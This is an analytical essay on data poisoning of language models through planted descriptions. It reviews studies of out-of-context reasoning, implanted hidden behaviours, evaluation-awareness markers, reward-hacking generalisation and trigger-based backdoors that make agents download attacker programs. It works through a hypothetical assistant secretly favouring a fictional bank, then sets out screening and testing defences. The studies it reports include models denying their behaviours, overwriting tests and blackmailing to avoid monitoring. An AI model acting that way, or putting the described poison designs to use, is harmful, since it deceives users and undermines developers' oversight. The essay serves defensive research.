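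Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar effect in GPT-4o. They invented Axolotl, a chatbot that prefers words beginning with vowels, and trained GPT-4o in stages on replies that contained more and more of these words. The model took on the habit more strongly if it had first trained on descriptions of Axolotl and two other chatbots. The comparison model had not trained on any descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name Axolotl mattered or whether reading about vowels was enough.

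### Tens of thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is the same idea on a much larger scale. Berglund and colleagues used 300 descriptions of each chatbot, while *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 documents for each behaviour and a far more capable model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers invented an AI called PRISM-4, made by Nexus Research, and gave it 14 behaviours, training a separate model for each. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. For each behaviour, a language model wrote a fictional history in which researchers discover it, along with about ten key facts, and a second model turned these into articles and reports. The researchers also trained comparison models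 on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

Both methods worked. Given a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that identified them as PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour, all the models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. A smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, also acquired the behaviours. These measurements came after a second round of training, which was meant to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour and included 1,000 demonstrations of it, so the strength of the behaviour can't be attributed to the documents alone. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the documents alone were enough to produce it.

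Their models also failed to act on part of the description. The instructions for writing the fictional history specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behaviour, yet every model trained on the documents frequently admitted to it until the second round of training. The documents may have given much less space to the denial than to the behaviour. The denial may also be harder to learn from text that repeatedly describes the behaviour, because that text makes an admission more likely.

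Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, taught Qwen3.5-27B a conditional rule by training it on 164,470 documents. The documents describe a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add § to an answer whenever they believe that someone is testing them. They came from 11 key facts, with 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type.

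After this training, the model could follow the rule, but it wrote out long reasoning about whether the prompt was a test and whether to add the symbol. The researchers then trained it on edited examples to remove this reasoning while keeping the symbol. When the prompt identified it as an X100 model, the final version added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of its answers to ordinary users' requests. Those rates reflect training on the edited examples as well as on the documents.

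Donnelly and colleagues built on work by Hua and colleagues, whose model adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a program uses) to its Python code during testing but not in normal use. That model also treats any conversation with one fictional company as a test. Both projects instilled a conditional behaviour with the help of documents, but neither did so with documents alone in a model that answers without thinking.

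Documents can also describe a model's existing identity or AI systems in general. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that describe Claude as often reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. The models became more sycophantic and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code, although ordinary post-training removed the most severe behaviour. Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects without removing them.

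### A belief that didn't have the intended effect

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against relying on descriptions. Jose and Stastny studied a known side effect of reward hacking, in which a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. One remedy is to tell the model, in the prompts used during that training, that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could prevent the spread in advance.

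Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as helping developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model seemed to believe this. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

The researchers then gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing the tests, so cheating was rewarded. They measured misalignment as an average of ten scores, including how often the model would blackmail someone to avoid being monitored and how often it would frame a colleague. The documents made misalignment worse, with four runs that used them scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 and five runs without them scoring between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four scoring above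 the other five would be 1 in 126. By contrast, telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

In a second experiment, documents did change what the model learned later. About 19,000 documents said that AIs that hack their rewards also prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Neither training on these documents alone nor learning to cheat alone had much effect on the model's answers to ethical questions, but the two together made the model much more consequentialist. This resembles the result with cheese preferences, where documents determined how a model generalised from a narrow set of demonstrations.

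Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Pretraining presumably links cheating with other bad behaviour, but not with any theory of ethics. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. One tries to prevent a change and the other to cause one, and they use different documents and measures. Jose and Stastny also tested only one model, and they acknowledge that more or better documents might have worked.

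The first experiment shows that a model's stated beliefs poorly predict how later training will change it. Jose and Stastny cite a related result from Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI. Training on documents about aligned AI improved behaviour in situations like those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests and after the model learned to reason.

### How the successes fit the two limits

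These results may seem to conflict with the reversal curse and two-hop failure, but the sample documents and prompts suggest otherwise.

Some of the documents name the AI before describing its behaviour, which is the order the model can use. Among the paraphrases in *Taken out of context*, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" puts the name first, while "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts it last. A prompt that names Pangolin requires the model to go from the name to German, so it can rely on the first kind of sentence. The later studies used far more documents, in many formats, and the name probably comes first in many of them, because an article about PRISM-4 will normally introduce PRISM-4 before describing a particular behaviour. The results with reversed instructions suggest that models would act on the descriptions far less if every document put the behaviour first.

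The rule also appears next to its cue in the documents. A single sentence about the X100 models can contain the name, the condition and the symbol. Only one test split the information between documents, by replacing Pangolin's name with a label, and the models did badly on it.

The third advantage is that the prompt usually identifies the model. PRISM-4's system prompt names both the model and its maker, so the model doesn't need to work out that the documents are about itself. Some of the other documents describe an identity that the model may already have, such as Claude, or make claims about AI in general. The one abridged document that Jose and Stastny print in their main text is a magazine-style article about how the industry came to value reward hacking. It doesn't describe a particular model that the model being trained would have to recognise as itself.

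The symbol that Donnelly and colleagues taught the model comes closest to requiring two steps. The model has to recognise a test, then recall what X100 models do during one. But the model worked through this in writing, which reduces the second step to an ordinary lookup.

Imran and colleagues tested whether a model can identify itself without being given a name. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, Pangolin, Axolotl and Albatross. Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly. They then showed the models a conversation in which the assistant had behaved like one of the three, and asked the assistant what its name was and how it behaves. This task is called out-of-context abduction, because the model has to infer the best explanation for what it sees from facts it learned in training.

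GPT-4o could often work out from German replies that it was Pangolin. In the other five combinations of model and chatbot, the models struggled to give the right name, and GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels. The models were better at describing the behaviour, but they could do that from the conversation alone. To give the name, a model must go from behaviour to name, the reverse of what a prompt naming Pangolin requires, and must also recognise the rule from examples. One success out of six suggests that a model will rarely infer from its own behaviour which described chatbot it is.

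A simple experiment would show how much the successes depend on the name. Researchers could remove every mention of PRISM-4's maker from the 40,000 documents about it. Separate documents would state that Nexus Research makes PRISM-4, and the system prompt would name only the maker. If a model that answers immediately still showed the behaviour, it would have combined two implanted facts at a scale the 2023 tests never reached.

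### A recalled rule or a general tendency

Another possible explanation for these results is that training on many documents about flattery makes a model more likely to flatter in general, even if the model doesn't recall that PRISM-4 is the one that flatters.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) present evidence for this kind of change in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to always choose the safe option in a series of decisions. The model could then describe itself as cautious, although the options were not labelled in the training data. To see how it did this, they limited the fine-tuning to one layer and recorded what the new weights added to the model's hidden states. The additions pointed in almost the same direction for both the training examples and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

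Fine-tuning therefore acted much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. For the cautious model, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained a single vector directly instead of fine-tuning, the model did at least as well on the same tests. On this account, the model calls itself cautious because training has made the concept of caution more active in every context.

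Even a behaviour that depends on a cue may come from a single fixed vector. Wang and colleagues found that one such vector could make the model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They suggest that the vector changes what the model attends to, so it has an effect only when the trigger is present. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger, so this wasn't a case of successful out-of-context reasoning.

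The account doesn't transfer directly to descriptions of AI. The models in these experiments learned from examples or clues, such as the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. In the city experiments, the researchers added the vector only at the city's code name, which makes the change specific to that name. A vector that switches the model to German whenever it reads "Pangolin" would be hard to distinguish from a stored fact about Pangolin.

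The experiments with descriptions are also inconclusive. GPT-3 behaved differently as Raccoon and as Aardvark, but it could have told the tasks apart without the names, because one receives adjectives and the other countries. Quokka and Pangolin are a better comparison because they received the same questions. The largest GPT-3 scored 100% as Quokka and 0% as Pangolin, but it would have got the same scores by using Quokka's sentence under every name. *AuditBench* tested behaviour only in situations where it should appear, and always under the name PRISM-4, so a model that had become more flattering in general would have passed.

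Some evidence suggests that names matter. When Berglund and colleagues rewarded Llama for speaking German as the chatbot Pangolin, its use of German also rose when the prompt named other chatbots, but by less than a tenth as much. Most of that German came from the rewards, though, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of the descriptions alone.

*Shallow Beliefs* gives some support for a general tendency. The documents praised reward hacking, yet before any reinforcement learning they made the model more willing to use blackmail against a monitoring system. That is hard to explain if the model simply believed what it had read. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misbehaviour, regardless of how the documents described reward hacking.

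Testing a model under a different name, and under no name, would help to separate the two explanations. If reading about a behaviour makes it more likely everywhere, neither the reversal curse nor multi-hop failures would limit the effect, because the model wouldn't need to reverse a statement about its name or find a second fact. An attacker would then have less control over when the behaviour appears, and the developer would have more chances to notice it.

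## What can and cannot a descriptive poison make a model do?

A descriptive poison can make a model behave as described if the documents state the cue and the behaviour together. It is much less likely to work if the model answers immediately and the documents either state the rule only in reverse or split it between them. Researchers have confirmed that the first kind of poison works in a realistic poisoning experiment, but most of the evidence for the failures comes from experiments with harmless facts.

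### An assistant with a favourite bank

Suppose someone publishes documents saying that Pangolin, the assistant from Latent AI, favours a fictional bank called Larkmoor. A developer trains a model on them and deploys it as Latent AI's assistant, and a user asks where to open a savings account. For the poison to work, the model has to get from the cue to the conduct:

"Latent AI's assistant" → Pangolin → favours Larkmoor → recommends Larkmoor

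The task is easiest for the model when the documents say outright that Latent AI's assistant recommends Larkmoor to savers. The prompt then contains the cue, and the model needs only one lookup, in the order it learned. Most of the successful experiments with described chatbots had this form. The model should therefore often recommend Larkmoor, as long as the documents are numerous and varied and later training doesn't teach it to give neutral advice.

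Now suppose that the documents always name the bank before the assistant, as when a page about Larkmoor ends by mentioning Pangolin's preference. Training on them makes "Pangolin" more likely after "Larkmoor", but does little to make "Larkmoor" more likely after "Pangolin". A user who asks for a bank should therefore get an ordinary answer. But if the user asks how Larkmoor compares with another bank, the prompt contains the name that came first in training, and the model could then recall that Pangolin favours Larkmoor. A rule stated only in this order might bias comparisons without affecting answers to open questions.

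Documents could also split the rule, with some saying only that Latent AI makes Pangolin and others only that Pangolin favours Larkmoor. A user's prompt that mentions only Latent AI then requires two lookups. Models stayed at chance on the equivalent questions about invented couples. Zhu and colleagues, whose one-layer theory predicts the reversal curse, also proved that their model can learn that A leads to B and that B leads to C, yet remain unable to go straight from A to C. They add that it might learn the direct step if one training text contained both links. If the developer's system prompt names Pangolin, the model needs only one lookup, even when the documents split the rule.

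### When the model already knows one of the facts

The result is harder to predict in the remaining case, where the natural fact comes first in the chain and the implanted one second. If Pangolin were a real product that people had written about for years, the model would already have learned who makes it, and only Pangolin's preference in banks would be new. Small models trained on symbols scored near chance in this arrangement unless their training had already used the new fact as a second step.

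A result in Shi (2026), *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, seems to contradict this. Shi taught altered versions of real facts to three models of about seven or eight billion weights, then asked them two-hop questions without chain of thought. When the altered fact was the second hop, models given ordinary fine-tuning answered correctly 81–89% of the time.

However, the models may not have been combining facts. Fine-tuning had just made the words that answer such a question more likely. Shi trained on one case at a time, with 40 passes through the data, and afterwards the models kept only 26–42% of their previously correct answers to the same kind of question about other people and things. They may have learned to give the new answer too readily. A model with that problem would recommend Larkmoor under other assistants' names too, which would make the poison easier to notice. A few documents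 in a huge pretraining corpus are also less likely to make a model overuse an answer than intensive training on one fact.

If the documents say that Pangolin favours banks from Tallinn and leave the model to work out which banks those are, the implanted fact comes first instead. Llama answered about 20% of such questions correctly in the experiment with Nadia's favourite programming language. Shi's models answered about 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. They had answered 51–54% of the same kind of questions correctly using the original facts, so they chained newly taught facts only a little more than half as often as facts from pretraining.

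Shi attributes the shortfall to how fine-tuning stores the new fact. The second lookup reads the bridge entity from the model's middle layers, but fine-tuning mostly changes what the model is about to output. In one model, the hidden state that the second lookup reads was still closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62% of questions. When Shi added a term to the training loss to correct this state, accuracy rose to 62–71%. An attacker who can only publish documents can't change the loss. But a developer who used this kind of method to make new facts more useful would presumably make planted facts more useful too.

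The table gives predictions for a model that answers immediately and whose prompt names only the company, unless stated otherwise.

| What the documents contain | Predicted result | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and conduct together, cue first | Often recommends Larkmoor | Hu and colleagues; the PRISM-4 models | High that it can work, low on how often |
| Bank always before assistant, prompt names Pangolin | Rarely recommends it unless the user mentions it | Invented celebrities; reversed instructions | High for recall, moderate for conduct |
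| Rule split between documents | Rarely recommends it | Invented couples, tested by Balesni and colleagues | Moderate, as nobody has tested the largest recent models |
| New rule about an assistant whose maker the model knows | Unclear | Symbolic models near chance; Shi's models at 81–89% | Low |
| New rule that relies on a natural fact, prompt names Pangolin | Sometimes follows the rule, perhaps 20–30% of the time | Balesni and colleagues; Shi | Moderate |

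The percentages in the table come from questions with one right answer. Giving advice is different, because a model can learn about Pangolin's preference and still recommend a bank that has more coverage in its training data. The predictions are therefore more reliable for ranking the arrangements than for estimating how often each would work.

### Descriptions compared with demonstrations

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of documents that state both the trigger and the behavior. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used ordinary, unpoisoned post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The attack succeeded if the trigger led the agent to issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

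The researchers used two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the command. The table shows success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

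| Model size | File path, descriptions | File path, demonstrations | Unusual string, descriptions | Unusual string, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that descriptions planted in pretraining can affect what an agent does after clean post-training. Models trained without the poison never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. The attack worked about as well on file paths missing from the poison documents as on those included, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

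The highest figures come from giving the model 32 attempts at each prompt. In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time for the file path and 1.8% for the unusual string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³²). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of prompts. With descriptions and the file path, the middle-sized model's success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across training runs.

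The reason descriptions did so much better is less clear. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite the pattern of response that a demonstration teaches, but never correct the belief that a description teaches. However, the demonstrations also imitated conversation formats that the finished agent didn't use, and the descriptions came in a wider range of styles. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show that descriptions are always better.

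The result supports the prediction for documents that link the cue directly to the conduct. The researchers did not test the other predictions, because they did not compare different word orders or split the rule between documents. They say they have not shown that triggers requiring a model to combine information would last as well. They planted a fixed command. Recommending Larkmoor by name is similarly simple, but working out what would most benefit Larkmoor in an unfamiliar situation is much further from anything they tested.

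### When the poison comes in pieces

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, split a poison between training samples. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions. In some of these, the written reasoning switched to solving a different problem, with a false claim that it was equivalent to the original, while the question and the final answer stayed correct. Separate samples linked a first problem to a second, the second to a third and the third to a fourth, so a model that followed every link would solve the fourth problem when asked the first.

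With 20 to 70 samples for each link, the model's reasoning ended on a different problem in 10–64% of test cases, but only 3–14% of final answers were about the wrong problem. The most effective variation that kept the training answers correct raised the share of such answers to 19%. The poisoned samples made up roughly 6–17% of the training data, far more than an outsider could contribute to pretraining.

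The model rarely followed two links in a row. With 70 samples for each link, its reasoning moved from the first problem to the second 80% of the time and from the second to the third 79% of the time. If these steps were independent, it would have gone from the first problem to the third about 63% of the time. It did so 3% of the time, and it never reached the fourth problem from the first.

This resembles the failure to combine facts from separate documents, but it probably has a different cause. The model was writing out its reasoning, so it could read the name of the second problem before looking for the next link. Every poisoned sample showed it solving the new problem to the end, so it had practised stopping after one link. The correct final answers have a similar explanation. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their training should have taught the model to ignore the poisoned reasoning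 when answering.

In one variation, the researchers made the final answers wrong only in the samples for the last link. The model then gave a poisoned answer 84% of the time when asked the problem that began that link. For the two earlier problems, it did so 14% of the time, no more often than before. The model had learned the bad answer for the problem in the poisoned samples, but the poison did not spread to the problems that led to it.

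In a small exception to one-way learning, the model followed a link backwards in up to about 6% of test cases, although the samples presented it in only one direction. The false steps were claims that two problems were equivalent, so a model that writes out its reasoning has grounds to follow the link in either direction.

The researchers added these samples during fine-tuning, and all of them demonstrated reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about descriptions planted in pretraining. They do show that splitting a poison into innocent-looking pieces makes it harder to detect but much less effective.

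### Why 250 documents may not be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models more text. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size a simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

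The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they continued pretraining an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Developers therefore cannot rely on a larger body of clean text to dilute a poison.

But 250 documents is not a general estimate of what a poisoner needs. The documents in the gibberish experiment contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so they trained the model directly on the behaviour. A document about Pangolin's favourite bank trains the model on a statement about the behaviour, and the model still has to turn that statement into advice. Gibberish is also unusually simple, since the model responds the same way to every prompt. The researchers note that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that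 more complex behaviour may need more data.

They also did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor. Hu and colleagues used far more than 250 demonstrations, but these had almost no effect by the end of post-training.

Experiments with descriptions have used anywhere from hundreds of documents for each behaviour to tens of thousands. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of descriptive poison on their largest model, using the unusual string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000, it did so on 20.0%. The results don't reveal a threshold, and an intermediate amount gave 0.8%, less than the smallest did, which the researchers attribute to having only one training run for each amount.

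The finding that larger models don't need more poison may carry over better than the number itself. Hu and colleagues gave all three sizes of model the same amounts of poison and clean text, and the largest model learned the most from the poison. But they did not test whether a fixed number of descriptions still works when larger models also get more clean text.

### How a poison might get round the limits

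The predictions assume that the model answers immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. If the model writes that it is Latent AI's assistant and must therefore be Pangolin, the split between documents no longer protects it. All four models that failed on the invented couples did well once they wrote out the steps.

This route still has two limits. The model needs a reason to recall Pangolin, and a question about savings accounts may not give it one. The model may also notice the problem as it writes. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, it sometimes questioned the false link and returned to the original problem, although it openly argued about the discrepancy in only 17 of 680 cases. This protection may be even weaker in the case of the bank, because a preference for Larkmoor conflicts with very little of what the model already knows, unlike a false claim in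 mathematics.

A poison could also avoid rules about particular assistants. If thousands of pages praised Larkmoor, a model might recommend it under any assistant name, much as it would recommend any bank with good reviews. The pages needn't mention AI, and the link from savings accounts to Larkmoor takes only one step, so neither the reversal curse nor multi-hop failures would prevent this. Tice and colleagues showed that documents about AI in general can have a similarly broad effect. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since they paid only about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens of documents.

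But an attacker who relies on a general tendency gives up secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That seems right for political bias, which evaluators look for, but perhaps none of them check whether a model favors one savings account over another.

Confining a tendency to one setting is also difficult. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for safety in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave inside a specially marked context but behave well elsewhere, then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice inside that context. Outside that context, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents.

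The documents therefore helped contain the behaviour, but it returned more often when prompts resembled those used in fine-tuning, even without the marker. The results also did not hold reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues controlled the whole training process and used about 300 million tokens of these documents, most of which contained both an explanation and examples of the behaviour. An outsider who wanted only Pangolin to favour Larkmoor would have much less control.

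Developers could also undo the limits by accident. If they have a language model rewrite web pages before training, a rewritten page may name Pangolin before Larkmoor where the original named the bank first. Model-written reversals almost eliminated the reversal curse for the invented celebrities. Rewriting could also supply the variety that makes a description effective. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on repeated copies of each chatbot's description, replacing a tenth of the copies with paraphrases raised its performance above that of an untrained model.

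No poisoning experiment described here measured the effect of such rewriting. Rewriting seems most likely to repair a reversed rule, because a single document contains everything the rewriter needs. It is less likely to join two halves of a split rule, since the rewriter would have to see both documents together or recall one while rewriting the other.

### Which documents deserve most scrutiny

Developers can't check every document equally closely. The experiments suggest that they should first check text that links an AI's name, maker or situation to something the AI does, especially if the link appears within a single passage. A filter for chat transcripts alone would miss the kind of poison that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

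Developers should also look for the same claim in many different wordings. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave the paraphrases, which had an effect in the 2023 experiments when exact copies had none. Grouping documents by what they claim would be more useful. If many pages from unrelated sites all reported the same obscure preference of the same assistant, they would be worth a human's attention even if each page looked harmless.

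This wouldn't distinguish planted claims from true ones, because many sites may also report a genuine partnership between an assistant and a bank. Developers therefore also need to know where text came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of the data that went into a model and its origin. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model learned a way for users to bypass its safeguards from that text.

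Recording which website a text came from may not be detailed enough, because a developer who trusts a site for its articles may also be training on its comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that attackers can reach pretraining data through public discussion interfaces, where strangers add text to other people's pages. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text would survive web crawling and data cleaning, and so could poison a model.

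Developers can give lower priority to screening documents that state a rule only in reverse, or state only half of it, but they shouldn't skip them. A reversed rule may still matter when a user mentions the bank, and a model may combine the halves of a rule when it reasons in writing. Developers who rewrite their data should screen it again afterwards, because the model learns from the rewritten version.

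Automatic screening for suspicious logic is unlikely to be enough. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag inconsistencies in training samples. It flagged 63.8% of the poisoned samples in one set, but also 43.9% of the harmless ones. If one sample in 1,000 were poisoned, about one in 690 flagged samples would be poisoned, so checking flagged samples would be little better than checking samples at random. A filter might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary descriptions than on messy mathematical reasoning, but it would also have less to detect, since a sentence about a favourite bank contains no error in logic.

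### What tests can and can't settle

A developer who finds a suspicious claim might ask the model about it. If the model outputs that Pangolin favours Larkmoor, it has learned the claim but may not act on it. GPT-3, for example, described the invented chatbots' tasks far more reliably than it performed them.

Failure to recall the claim doesn't show that the model is unaffected either. The developer may have asked in the direction that the documents didn't teach, so it helps to ask both which bank Pangolin favours and which assistant favours Larkmoor. The model may also have learned a general preference for the bank that it can't report, or later training may have taught it to deny the preference.

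The developer can also run a silent test, in which the model has to answer immediately, and check whether the planted rule affects the answer. If the model recommends Larkmoor, the developer has found a real problem. If it doesn't, the poison may be harmless, but there are several other possible explanations.

The model may be able to act on the rule only when it writes out its reasoning. If so, a test of the split rule that allows no written reasoning would give a misleading result for a product that reasons before answering. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can produce failures that would not occur in models trained and used normally. They recommend testing agents on complete tasks while another model watches their reasoning, to judge how well monitoring works. Likewise, a developer should test the model in the form that people will use.

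A developer who tests a model only after pretraining can also miss the effect of a descriptive poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, one of the three largest models trained on descriptions with the file-path trigger scored only 1.3% after pretraining, but all three scored at least 83.8% after the first stage of clean post-training. The researchers explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format, so it couldn't show what it had picked up.

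The test also has to contain the right trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Even with the trigger, a small test can easily miss a rare behaviour.

To test the bank example better, the developer could ask the model for financial advice many times, with and without written reasoning. Some prompts would name Pangolin, some only Latent AI, some a different assistant, and some none. Others would mention Larkmoor alongside rival banks. If the model recommended Larkmoor only under Pangolin's name, that would suggest a stored rule about Pangolin, while recommendations under every name would suggest a general preference. Because Larkmoor is fictional, any unprompted recommendation would be suspicious. With a real bank, the developer would need to compare the model with one trained without the suspect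 documents, since a good bank deserves some recommendations.

Developers can also monitor what a deployed model does. Hu and colleagues favour this for agents because a poisoned agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and software can block the command or ask a person to approve it, whatever the trigger was. Monitoring is a weaker defence against biased advice, because a recommendation of Larkmoor looks like any other and the bias shows up only when someone compares many replies.
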